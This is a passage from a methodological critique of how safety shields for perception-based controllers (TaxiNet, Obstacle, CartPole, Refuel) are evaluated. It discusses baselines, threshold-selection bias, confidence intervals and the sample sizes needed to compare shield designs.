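Each threshold gives a shield one failure rate and one stuck rate. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds shows how much the stuck rate rises as the failure rate falls. Scarbro and Mangal tested nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and published such plots for TaxiNet and Obstacle. Their main comparison, however, uses only one threshold per shield, the one with the fewest failures.

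For the single-belief shield on TaxiNet, this rule selects β = 0.95, where 71 of 200 runs failed and 31 got stuck. At β = 0.90, 72 runs failed and only 2 got stuck. The rule accepts 29 extra stuck runs to avoid one failure, and a reader who sees only the selected point would think that this shield gets stuck much more often than it has to. (Choosing the threshold after seeing the results can also make a shield look better than it is.)

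An evaluator can also use a curve to check whether a shield does better than stopping runs at random. Suppose an engineer uses the single-belief shield at β = 0.90 but cancels a random 21% of runs before they start and counts them as stuck. The stuck rate rises to 21.5%, the same as the envelope shield's, and the failure rate falls from 36% to 28.5%. The envelope shield's failure rate is 25.5%, so random stopping would achieve all but 3 points of its 10.5-point advantage.

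On a plot, random cancellation moves a shield along a straight line towards the corner where every run gets stuck and none fails. A more cautious shield is worth having only if its point lies below that line. On Obstacle, starting from the single-belief shield at β = 0.95, the comparison looks like this:

| Shield | Stuck | Failed | Single-belief with random cancellation, same stuck rate |
|---|---|---|---|
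| Envelope | 80.5% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Sampled-belief | 86.0% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

The envelope shield is slightly better than random cancellation here, and the sampled-belief shield is worse.

When two shields' curves cross, the better choice depends on how much harm a stop does. In aviation, *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) similarly plots risk ratio against alert rate for several versions of the ACAS X logic to show how much extra alerting each gain in safety requires.

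## What should a shield be compared with?

At β = 0.90, the single-belief shield fails in 36% of runs on TaxiNet. To judge that result, we need to know how often the same controller fails without a shield, which Scarbro and Mangal don't report. They say their method improves safety, but they compare it only with other shields.

A full comparison needs five reference points, and the three main studies each cover only some of them:

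| Reference point | What it helps to measure | Carr and colleagues, 2023 | Scarbro and colleagues, 2025 | Scarbro and Mangal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | the shield's whole effect | yes | no | no |
| Perfect-perception shield given the most likely state | the gain from allowing for uncertainty | no | yes | no |
| Perfect-perception shield given the true state | the harm done by perception errors | yes | no | no |
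| Shield that always stops | how far stopping explains a low failure rate | no | no | no |
| Rival designs, tuned with equal effort | whether this design is the best available | no | no | partly |

### Two baselines at the ends of the threshold range

A threshold shield with β = 0 allows every action, so it is the same as no shield. With β above 1, it blocks every action and always stops. Adding β = 0 to the nine thresholds that Scarbro and Mangal tested would have given the unshielded result with 200 more runs per system. The always-stop result needs no runs, because by definition 0% of runs fail and 100% get stuck.

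The unshielded result matters most for the current-reading shield. At β = 0.85 on TaxiNet, this shield never gets stuck and fails in 64% of runs. It uses only one reading, while the controller it overrides uses the last ten readings and actions, so the shield may replace good decisions with worse ones. It helps only if the controller alone fails in more than 64% of runs, and does harm if the controller alone fails in fewer. The possible range is wide, since under the motion rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues published, an unshielded controller choosing commands at random would fail in more than 99% of twenty-step runs.

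The always-stop shield would win or tie on every system under the lowest-failure rule used in the main 2026 comparison. For the sampled-belief shield on Refuel with random tables, this rule selected β = 0.95, where all 200 runs got stuck. At β = 0.60, the same shield completed 37 runs and failed in one.

On TaxiNet, the support shield has an empty winning region, so it should block every action and never fail. Yet with random tables, 18 of its 200 runs failed. The shield must have allowed some actions, or the runs started differently than its model assumes. One possible cause is that the test can produce readings that the shield's model treats as impossible.

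### Carr and colleagues: with and without a shield

In their 2023 study, Carr and colleagues mainly compared shielded agents with unshielded ones. They trained agents in the six gridworlds with five learning algorithms: REINFORCE, DQN, double DQN, PPO and a version of soft actor-critic with a recurrent memory. REINFORCE agents trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps, with at most 100 steps per episode.

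The violation counts for REINFORCE cover four conditions and are averages over the six gridworlds. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the percentages assume that both columns cover 5,000 episodes.

| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 (63%) | 1,023 (20%) |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 (37%) | 502 (10%) |
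| Shield removed gradually | 27 (0.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |

The two zeros follow from the set-up. Carr and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation if its model contains exactly the transitions possible in the world. Their test world was a simulation of that same model, so any violation would have meant a software bug. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* uses the same five algorithms and also compares shielded agents with unshielded ones. It warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model's graph is wrong. Neither study measures how often such violations would occur.

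The unshielded row is more informative because it shows that learning alone did not make these tasks safe. After 5,000 episodes of practice, an unshielded agent still broke the rules in about a fifth of episodes on average, though results varied widely between gridworlds. In Obstacle, an unshielded random policy ended with a large penalty 95% of the time, while in Evade the shield mostly prevented collisions that were unlikely even without it.

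The removal experiments tested whether an agent can learn safe habits from a shield and keep them after it is removed. In the sudden condition, the shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes and off afterwards, so all 1,867 violations must have happened in the other 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. The agent had relied on the shield and still had to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. In the gradual condition, the shield was active with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally experienced the consequences of an unsafe choice while the shield still prevented most of them. There were only 27 violations during learning, partly because the shield was still on for some of that time. The 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agent had learned to imitate the shield.

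A shield of this kind estimates where the machine might be and can block actions. Carr and colleagues separated these two functions by giving some agents the estimate, called the belief support, as an extra input without any blocking. These agents learned faster, most clearly in Avoid and Obstacle, but they still made unsafe choices. The shield helped more than the estimate alone. The estimate also helped shielded agents. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that didn't receive it as an input spent roughly 2,000 episodes learning what its readings implied.

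The 2026 comparison has no such condition. Its belief-tracking shields use exact transition probabilities to estimate where the machine is, while the controller receives only a list of recent readings and actions. Passing a shield's belief to the controller, without blocking any actions, might therefore provide some of the benefit credited to the shield.

A more detailed reward is another alternative to a shield. Carr and colleagues tried one that gave agents frequent feedback on their progress. It sped up early learning but could lower final performance, and it seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Shielded agents did consistently better than unshielded ones, with or without the more detailed reward.

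### The true state as a reference

A shield that receives the true state should never fail from a safe start on the four systems from 2026, because every failure in those systems comes from imperfect perception. Running it would still be worthwhile, because a failure would reveal a programming error, and the share of proposals it blocked would show how often the trained controller chooses something unsafe.

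The same reference, the lowest possible failure rate, is far from zero on the 2025 taxiway, where the aircraft ignores one command in ten. It can be calculated because Scarbro and colleagues publish the full motion rules. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, always knows its true state and always receives the best command still fails in about 13% of twenty-step runs and 20% of thirty-step runs. No shield can improve on these rates without stopping the aircraft. If a shield fails in 25% of twenty-step runs, better perception or decisions could prevent at most about half of those failures.

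### The 2025 study: a baseline that could not stop

Scarbro and colleagues compared their conformal shield with a perfect-perception shield that receives the network's single best guess. Both use the same network, so the comparison isolates the effect of replacing that guess with a calibrated set.

A small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot4, stood in for the aircraft in the Gazebo simulator. The researchers placed it at random on a simulated taxiway and recorded its true position and angle with each of the 5,500 camera images. They used 60% of the images for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. They built the network on MobileNetV2, a compact image model. To make it more robust, they varied the brightness and contrast of training images, added noise and flipped some images left to right. Flipping an image taken from the left of the centreline makes it look like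 one taken from the right, so the network would learn wrong answers unless the labels were swapped too.

A table records how often each true state produced each prediction set in the test images. It is rough, especially for rare sets, because there were only 825 test images for 15 states, or 55 per state on average. The PRISM calculations used this table for perception errors and started every run on the centreline.

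They set the coverage level κ to 0.95, 0.99 or 0.995, and the highest risk that an allowed action could carry over a five-step look-ahead to 30%, 20% or 10%. For each of the nine combinations, they calculated results for the worst, random and safest choices among the allowed actions. The safest action was the one with the lowest maximum risk across all states in the prediction set.

These three rules replace a trained controller, so the results don't depend on how well anyone trained one. In the worst case, PRISM can choose actions using the aircraft's true state, which is equivalent to a controller that can detect camera errors and exploit them to cause a crash. The result is a valid upper limit for any controller, but a real one works from the same images as the shield and would rarely come close to that limit. The gap between the worst and safest results measures how much safety still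 depends on the controller when the shield is in use.

Higher coverage and a stricter risk limit each made failures less likely and getting stuck more likely. At κ = 0.95, tightening the risk limit reduced failures while adding few stuck runs, which suggests that the shield was removing dangerous actions and not only ending runs early.

The baseline could never get stuck, because the perfect-perception shield allowed at least one action in every state. (If each look-ahead step is a full control step, this can't be true at the 10% limit, because an aircraft at the far right and heading right fails within five steps about 20% of the time, even with the best commands.) Never getting stuck helps the baseline on success rate and hurts it on failure rate. At the higher coverage levels, the conformal shield had fewer failures than the baseline and also fewer successes. Any shield that stopped often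 would produce the same pattern, so this result provides little evidence about prediction sets.

The result at κ = 0.95 is much stronger. Scarbro and colleagues found that the conformal shield had a higher success rate than this baseline, which is possible only if it prevented more failures than it added stuck runs. The shield therefore has the advantage even if a stop is considered as bad as a crash.

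A fairer baseline would also be able to stop. For example, the perfect-perception shield could use the network's best guess but block every action when the softmax value of that guess is below a cut-off. The cut-off could be set so that both shields get stuck equally often. Any remaining difference in failures would then come from the prediction sets rather than the option to stop.

### Giving rival designs an equal chance

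Of the three studies, only the 2026 study compares several shield designs, but it did not tune them equally. It reports the best of nine settings for each threshold shield, while the support shield had one setting.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can introduce a large bias. Suppose all nine thresholds had a true failure rate of 35%. With 200 runs at each, the lowest measured rate would be about 30% on average, so selection alone would produce an apparent improvement of 5 points. With three settings, the apparent improvement would be about 3 points. The later test against the conformal shield also had this imbalance, with six thresholds against three coverage levels. Choosing each shield's setting on one set of runs and reporting its results on a new set would remove this bias.

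The support shield could also have had a tunable threshold. An engineer could treat any reading with a probability below, say, 1% as impossible, which would shrink the supports and might leave some winning supports on TaxiNet. The shield would lose its guarantee of zero risk, but it already lacks that guarantee in a test where its model omits readings that can occur. The comparison shows that the original design is unusable on TaxiNet, but it doesn't rule out other shields based on sets of states.

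The simplest baseline is also missing. A perfect-perception shield that looks up the most likely state could take that state from either the latest reading or a running belief. The running-belief version would have the same memory as the single-belief shield but no threshold, so comparing it with the single-belief shield would show what the threshold adds.

### The controller behind the shield

A shield's results depend on the controller it was tested with. Scarbro and Mangal trained a DQN, a neural network that scores each possible action, for 500 episodes on each of the four systems. On TaxiNet, that is at most 10,000 steps. Carr and colleagues trained the same algorithm for 100,000 steps in their 2023 study and still found that it struggled to reach the best policy. Scarbro and Mangal's 2026 controller began training by acting entirely at random, and about 8% of its actions were still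 random when training ended, though they turned off random actions for the tests. A poorly trained controller makes more mistakes for a shield to catch, so the same shield might improve a better-trained controller much less.

They report no repeat training runs. Two controllers trained in the same way from different random starting points can behave differently, and 200 test runs of one controller can't show this. If the failure rate varied between controllers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of a 36% failure rate would be 6 points instead of 3.4. Differences between shields would be less affected because they all filter the same controller, but that controller's behavior might still suit a particular shield. Training five controllers and testing every shield with each of them would show how much the results depend on the controller.

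It also matters whether the controller trained with the shield on. The 2026 study added shields to controllers that had finished training without one. Carr and colleagues didn't test that case. They tested agents that had trained and run with a shield, agents that had done both without one, and agents that had lost their shield during training. A shield that is present throughout training shapes what the controller learns, while one added later has to correct behavior that is already fixed. The added shield can also disrupt a controller with memory, because its list of recent actions now includes some that it didn't choose.

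Finally, Scarbro and Mangal replace a blocked action with a randomly chosen allowed one, which can be less safe than using the shield's scores to choose. In the earlier example, an aircraft is certainly at the far right and TaxiNet reads its heading as straight. The current-reading shield scores "left" at 96%, "straight" at 66% and "right" at 4%. At β = 0.6, it blocks a proposal to turn right and picks "left" or "straight" with equal probability, so the replacement is unsafe 19% of the time. Always choosing the allowed action with the highest score would reduce this to 4% with the same shield and threshold.

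Another option is to take the allowed action that the controller scores highest. A DQN already scores every action, so this needs no extra computation, and it keeps what the controller has learned about the task. Carr and colleagues did something similar by removing the blocked actions from the agent's list before it chose.

Random replacement affects some systems more than others. CartPole has only two actions, so blocking one leaves no choice. Blocking an action leaves at most two in TaxiNet and three in Obstacle, which has moves in four directions. The effect on the ranking of shields is hard to predict, because a strict shield replaces more of the controller's decisions but chooses from fewer and safer actions. Running each shield with both random and highest-score replacement would show how much of its failure rate comes from the replacement rule.

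## How large are the reported improvements, and how certain?

Scarbro and Mangal say in their abstract that their approach "improves the safety of the system over state-of-the-art baselines". Their main evidence is a comparison on four systems, with 200 simulated runs for each combination of shield, threshold and perception regime. They give a 95% confidence interval for every rate, but no interval or test for the difference between two shields. The differences, their intervals and the sample sizes below are this report's own calculations from the published rates.

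### Results by system

Scarbro and Mangal choose one of nine thresholds for each shield, and they do it in two ways. The lowest-failure rule takes the threshold with the fewest failed runs. The highest-safe rule takes the threshold with the most safe completions. These are the results with random perception tables, as percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely:

| System | Shield | Lowest-failure rule: β | Fail / stuck / safe | Highest-safe rule: β | Fail / stuck / safe |
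|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 0.90 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 0.90 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| | Single-belief | 0.95 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 0.90 | 36 / 1 / 63 |
| | Sampled-belief | 0.95 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 0.65 | 39 / 1 / 60 |
| | Current-reading | 0.95 | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 0.85 | 64 / 0 / 36 |
| | Support | none | 9 / 91 / 0 | none | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 0.95 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 0.80 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 |
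| | Single-belief | 0.95 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 0.90 | 30 / 28 / 42 |
| | Sampled-belief | 0.95 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.85 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 |
| | Current-reading | 0.95 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 0.90 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 |
| | Support | none | 1 / 99 / 0 | none | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole | Single-belief | 0.95 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.95 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| | Sampled-belief | 0.80 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 |
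| | Current-reading | 0.85 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.85 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| | Support | none | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | none | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | Single-belief | 0.90 | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0.50 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
| | Sampled-belief | 0.95 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
| | Current-reading | 0.90 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 0.50 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

The envelope shield, the paper's main proposal, was too slow for CartPole and Refuel, so the claim of improved safety is based on TaxiNet and Obstacle.

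The ranking on those two systems depends on the rule. On TaxiNet, the current-reading and support shields fail least, but neither completes any runs. Among the three shields that complete runs, the envelope shield fails least under the lowest-failure rule, at 25.5% compared with 35.5% for the single-belief shield. Under the highest-safe rule, the single-belief shield ranks above the envelope shield, completing 63% of its runs compared with 53%.

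The single-belief and envelope shields both finish the most runs safely at a threshold of 0.90, so their best results can be compared directly. Out of 100 runs, switching from the single-belief shield to the envelope shield prevents about 10 failures but adds about 20 stops, so about 10 fewer runs finish safely. On Obstacle, the envelope shield again fails least among the shields that complete runs, and the single-belief shield again completes the most, 42% against 31%.

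The shields' results hardly differ on CartPole. On Refuel, where the rover can't observe its fuel level or whether it has crashed, every shield reaches zero failures at some threshold by stopping at least 84% of runs.

The largest differences in the table are between shields with and without memory. Under the highest-safe rule, the single-belief shield completes 27 percentage points more of its TaxiNet runs than the current-reading shield (95% interval 18 to 36) and 32.5 points more on Obstacle (25 to 40). On Refuel it completes 35 points fewer (28 to 42). No correction for choosing among thresholds would erase gaps this large. However, the test draws each perception error independently, which favours shields with memory. The gap between the envelope and single-belief shields is much smaller.

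### Ten points, give or take nine

With n runs per shield and measured failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

On TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed in 51 of 200 runs and the single-belief shield in 71. Their failure rates differ by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9 points by the formula, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 points.

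The last column of the next table shows how many runs per shield an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, if the true rates equalled the measured ones.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Difference in points (95% interval) | Runs needed per shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random tables, envelope at 0.90 and single-belief at 0.95 | 25.5% and 35.5% | 10.0 (1.0 to 19.0) | 330 |
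| TaxiNet, random tables, both at 0.95 | 34.0% and 35.5% | 1.5 (−7.8 to 10.8) | 15,800 |
| Obstacle, random tables, both at 0.95 | 5.5% and 16.0% | 10.5 (4.5 to 16.5) | 135 |
| Obstacle, adversarial table, both at 0.95 | 7.5% and 12.0% | 4.5 (−1.3 to 10.3) | 680 |
| CartPole, random tables, sampled-belief and single-belief | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.9) | 1,550 |

By the same calculation, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, estimates that telling success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 apart takes about 356 trials per policy. With 200 runs, Scarbro and Mangal had roughly a 58% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap on TaxiNet. That is still a large test for robotics. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), evaluations of robot arms often use only 10 to 60 trials and don't address statistical validity. The shield tests, unlike those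 trials, can be run on a computer without a physical robot.

Of the two envelope results with random tables, the one on Obstacle is well supported, because its interval stays well above zero and both shields used the same threshold. With the adversarial table, the gap on Obstacle shrinks to 4.5 points and the interval includes zero. The two regimes are closer to two repetitions of one experiment than to an easy and a hard test, because the search for a harmful table was too weak to find one. Pooling the two regimes gives failure rates of 6.5% and 14%, a difference of 7.5 points with an interval of 3.3 to 11.7.

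The CartPole comparison is based on one failure against three. The formula above works badly for rates this close to zero, as *Physical AI* also warns, so that row uses an interval built from Wilson's method. The data are consistent with the sampled-belief shield being somewhat better than the single-belief shield, equally good, or somewhat worse.

The envelope shield's lead over the sampled-belief shield, a substitute that needs less computation, isn't established either. With random tables, the lead is 1 point on TaxiNet and 3 on Obstacle; with the adversarial table, it is 7.5 and 1. All four intervals include zero. On Obstacle with random tables, however, the envelope shield completes more runs when each shield is at its lowest-failure point, 14% against 5.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is surprising because, given the same history, the sampled-belief shield allows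 every action that the envelope shield allows, so it should get stuck less often. The runs must have taken different paths after the two shields allowed different actions. With the adversarial table, the difference in completed runs mostly disappears, at 14% against 12.5%.

### What zero failures in 200 runs rules out

On Refuel, all three shields have a failure rate of 0% under the lowest-failure rule with random tables. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 200 runs is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1.5%, so zero failures rule out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Scarbro and Mangal's two-sided intervals have an upper limit of 1.8%, which their table rounds to 2%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), so an evaluator would need about 3,000 such runs to show that a shield fails in fewer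 than one run in a thousand.

Even the 1.5% limit makes these shields look safer than the evidence supports, because most of the runs ended early. The single-belief shield got stuck in 84% of its Refuel runs. If the risk of getting stuck was constant from step to step, an average run lasted about 14 of its 30 steps, and the shield allowed about 2,800 actions in all. Observing no failures in 2,800 actions rules out a risk above about 0.1% per action, so the failure rate over 30 uninterrupted steps could be as high as about 3%.

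The current-reading shield at its loosest threshold failed in exactly 3% of runs and never got stuck. So the data don't show whether the actions the single-belief shield allowed were any safer than those allowed by a shield that almost never interfered.

### The effect of choosing a threshold afterwards

Testing each shield at nine thresholds gives it nine chances at a lucky result. The Bonferroni correction is a crude remedy that divides the permitted error among the comparisons. With nine comparisons, the interval for the ten-point gap on TaxiNet widens to −3 to 23 points, so the gap is no longer significant. The Obstacle gap is still significant, with an interval of 2 to 19 points.

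Medical researchers have measured this effect on real data. Studies of depression questionnaires often pick the cut-off score that works best in their own sample and then report its accuracy in that same sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as a whole population and drew thousands of small simulated studies from it. Choosing the cut-off afterwards overstated sensitivity, the share of depressed people whom the questionnaire identifies, by these amounts on average:

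| Participants per simulated study | Overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

The numbers don't apply directly to shields. Only one participant in ten was depressed, so a study of 200 people measured sensitivity on about 20, while each failure rate in the shield comparison is based on 200 runs. The bias is still in the same direction for shields, and the remedy is still more data or a separate sample.

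Both shields on TaxiNet had the same nine chances, so selection favours whichever was luckier. There is some reason to think this was the envelope shield. With random tables, its failure rate at β = 0.90, the figure used in the headline comparison, is 13 points below the average of its rates at 0.85 and 0.95. The dip could be real, because a stricter shield can sometimes cause a failure by blocking a good action, but no such dip appeared with the adversarial table. Luck alone doesn't explain it easily either, because the dip is more than three standard errors deep. Repeating the three conditions with new random seeds would test whether it is real.

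A better estimate comes from comparing the two shields at equal thresholds wherever the published figures allow it:

| TaxiNet condition | Envelope fails | Single-belief fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.90, random tables | 25.5% | 36.0% | 10.5 points |
| β = 0.95, random tables | 34.0% | 35.5% | 1.5 points |
| β = 0.90, adversarial table | 33.5% | 38.5% | 5.0 points |
| β = 0.95, adversarial table | 27.0% | 37.5% | 10.5 points |
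| All four together | 30.0% | 36.9% | 6.9 points |

The pooled difference has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 11.5 points. The envelope shield fails less in all four conditions, so it probably reduces failures on TaxiNet at a given threshold, by about 7 points rather than 10. Some selection bias may remain, because the only single-belief figures available at these thresholds are the ones the two rules picked.

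Those intervals cover only the luck of the runs. An earlier version of Scarbro and Mangal's paper shows how much else can move the result. It used the same number of runs and the same thresholds, but in the random regime it drew new reading probabilities at every step instead of once per run. Here are the lowest-failure results from both versions:

| | Envelope fails | Single-belief fails | Difference |
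|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, earlier version | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| TaxiNet, later version | 25.5% | 35.5% | 10 points |
| Obstacle, earlier version | 3% | 14% | 11 points |
| Obstacle, later version | 5.5% | 16% | 10.5 points |

The gap between the shields on Obstacle barely changed between versions. On TaxiNet, the envelope shield's failure rate fell by 14.5 points, which is more than the gap between the shields in either version and more than chance would easily produce. The cause isn't clear, because other details of the set-up may also have changed. The TaxiNet gap therefore may not depend on the shields alone.

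### Does the width of the intervals matter?

Unlike the other shields, the envelope shield works from ranges of reading probabilities. If these ranges make it safer, their width should affect the results. Scarbro and Mangal tested this on TaxiNet by varying α, the permitted error of each confidence interval, over eight values from 0.01 (wide intervals) to 0.30 (narrow ones). They ran three shields at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, again with 200 runs per setting.

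The width turned out to matter much less than the threshold. At 0.7 and 0.8, changing α made only a modest difference to the failure and stuck rates or to the order of the shields. At 0.9 the effect was visible but still secondary. These are the lowest failure rates that each shield reached at 0.9 with an adversarial table:

| Shield | Best α | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.025 | 27.0% | 19.5% | 53.5% |
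| Sampled-belief | 0.01 | 28.5% | 16.5% | 55.0% |
| Single-belief | 0.075 | 29.5% | 0.5% | 70.0% |

The envelope shield's advantage over the single-belief shield has shrunk to 2.5 points (interval −6 to 11), while its disadvantage in safe completions has grown to 16.5 points (interval 7 to 26). An engineer who saw only this table would choose the single-belief shield unless stops had almost no downside.

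The table also has a selection problem, because each row reports the best of eight α settings. The single-belief shield doesn't use the intervals when it decides, so α can affect it only by changing how bad the adversarial table can be. In the main comparison, with the same threshold and an adversarial table, it failed in 38.5% of runs. If that were its true failure rate at every α, the lowest of eight measured rates would be about 34% on average, so selection could explain roughly half of the drop to 29.5%. The rest may come from the adversarial tables, because the optimiser searched for new ones in this experiment.

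Scarbro and Mangal also measured how much the envelope overstates the danger. On 200 TaxiNet runs, they compared each action's worst-case score in the envelope with its lowest score among sampled beliefs. The envelope's score was lower by 0.048 on average when the sampled reading probabilities could change at every step, as the envelope allows, and by 0.063 when they stayed fixed for the whole run. The second comparison fits these tests better because the true probabilities never change during a run. About a quarter of the 0.063 gap therefore comes from guarding against changes that don't happen. Sampling can miss the true worst case, so part of either gap may be real danger.

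The average gap of 0.048 is nearly as large as the 0.05 difference between the neighbouring thresholds 0.90 and 0.95. This may explain why, on TaxiNet, the sampled-belief shield at 0.95 had about the same failure rate (26.5%) as the envelope shield at 0.90 (25.5%). If so, an engineer could get most of the envelope shield's effect by raising the threshold of the sampled-belief shield, which takes a quarter of the time to compute.

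Some disagreements were far larger than the average per action. Over whole runs, the gap had a median of 0.36, and in a tenth of runs it reached 0.98 or more. These figures are so high that they probably describe the worst moment of each run. A gap of 0.98 means that every sampled belief put the action's chance of being allowed near 100%, while the envelope could not exclude a chance near zero. Such blocks are hard to justify to an operator, and a tighter shape than a box would remove some of them.

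### The head-to-head with the conformal shield

To include the conformal shield, Scarbro and Mangal kept the aircraft's motion and the controller but took the perception errors from the simulated taxiway of Scarbro and colleagues. With random tables, the results were:

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Envelope | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
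| Sampled-belief, fewest failures | β = 0.80 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Sampled-belief, most safe runs | β = 0.70 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Conformal, fewest failures | κ = 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, most safe runs | κ = 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The single-belief and envelope shields each have one row because both rules chose the same threshold.

At its highest coverage level, the conformal shield fails far less often than any other shield, but only 2% of its runs finish. At its lowest level, it never gets stuck, but three quarters of its runs fail, and the single-belief shield has both fewer failures and more safe completions. Scarbro and Mangal conclude that the conformal shield reduces failures mainly by blocking most runs, and the figures are consistent with this. However, they tested only three coverage levels, and the share of stuck runs jumps from 0% at 0.95 to 85.5% at 0.995,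 so a level between those two might offer a better compromise.

According to the paper's table of these results, every entry comes from 200 runs, but the intervals for the three belief-based shields don't match that. The single-belief shield's failure rate of 47% has an interval of 37% to 57%, which is what 100 runs would produce. With 200 runs it would be 40% to 54%. All the belief-based rates are also whole percentages, as they must be with 100 runs, while the conformal rates include half points. So the belief-based rows very probably rest on 100 runs each. If they do, the single-belief shield's 13-point lead over the conformal shield in safe completions has an interval of 2 to 24 points, which still excludes zero, but narrowly.

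This experiment also tests the envelope shield a second time, with error rates from a different network. As in the main comparison, it fails less often than the single-belief shield. Its failure rate is 15 points lower with random tables and 17 points lower with an adversarial one. Assuming 100 runs per entry, the intervals for these differences are 2 to 28 and 3 to 31 points. The envelope shield also gets stuck in 46% of runs, up from 21.5% in the main comparison, probably because there was less data. The 2025 study had about 55 test images per state, while the original TaxiNet counts come from about 740 per state. If the shield's error-rate intervals were computed from the 2025 images, they would be three to four times as wide, and wide intervals make this shield strict.

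### Fewer failures or better choices?

By now the evidence that the envelope shield fails less often than the single-belief shield is fairly good. Whether it is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones is a different matter, because stopping more runs lowers the failure rate by itself. The test from earlier, in which an engineer runs the single-belief shield and cancels a random share of runs until the stuck rates match, separates the two. Extending it to all six comparisons between these shields gives:

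| Comparison | Stuck rate to match | Envelope fails | Single-belief with random cancellation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random tables | 21.5% | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| TaxiNet, adversarial table | 34.5% | 27.0% | 25.6% |
| Obstacle, random tables | 80.5% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| Obstacle, adversarial table | 78.5% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Simulated pictures, random tables | 46% | 32% | 30% |
| Simulated pictures, adversarial table | 41% | 39% | 34% |

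The envelope shield does better than random cancellation in two cases and worse in four, and on average it fails about 1 point more. None of these differences is large compared with its sampling error (about 8 points either way in the first row), so the envelope shield could be somewhat better or somewhat worse. But random cancellation is a very weak baseline. A shield that needs thousands of times more computing on TaxiNet to decide when to stop should clearly do better, and the six cases show no sign that it does.

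The conformal shield at κ = 0.995 does no better. It gets stuck in 85.5% of runs, fails in 12.5% and completes 2% safely. Cancelling enough single-belief runs to match that stuck rate would give 8% failures and 6.5% safe completions.

Scarbro and Mangal's conclusion is narrower than their abstract. They write that belief envelopes "are not a universal replacement for simpler shields" and appear most useful where point estimates are too optimistic and supports too coarse. They recommend the single-belief shield as the best lightweight default on these systems, and note that the choice of rule changes the ranking. The results support much of this. The support shield is too coarse for TaxiNet and Obstacle, where it completes nothing. At equal thresholds, the single-belief shield allows more failures than the envelope shield in every condition with published figures, which is consistent with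 its estimates being too optimistic. The CartPole results show no need for the added complexity of belief envelopes.

The data don't show that an envelope is needed to correct the single-belief shield's excessive optimism. That shield could also be made stricter in simpler ways, by raising its threshold above 0.95 or by making its reading probabilities more cautious, but the comparison included neither. The case for the envelope shield would be strongest if it kept its advantage over a single-belief shield tuned to stop equally often.

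### A procedure for the next comparison

An evaluator could choose a threshold using 200 runs at each candidate value, fix it, and then report results from a fresh set of runs. It also helps to decide beforehand how bad a stop is compared with a failure, because the best threshold depends on it. The lowest-failure rule gives a stop no penalty, and the highest-safe rule penalizes it as much as a failure. For most real machines, the appropriate penalty is somewhere in between.

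The fresh runs should be paired, so that both shields get the same starting state and the same random numbers for motion and perception. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested this idea on a simulated economy and found that pairing narrows the uncertainty when paired outcomes tend to agree, and does no harm when they are unrelated. The number of pairs required depends on how often the two shields disagree, because McNemar's test ignores every pair in which both shields have the same result. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), 57 matched pairs are enough for this method to detect a difference of twenty points between two robot policies.

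If exactly one of the two shields fails in 20% of pairs, about 155 pairs would be enough to detect the ten-point gap on TaxiNet, compared with 330 separate runs per shield. The saving is uncertain in advance because paired runs can diverge.

An evaluator who doesn't want to fix the number of runs can use a sequential test. The one that Snyder and colleagues propose keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pair, it multiplies the score by

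1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)

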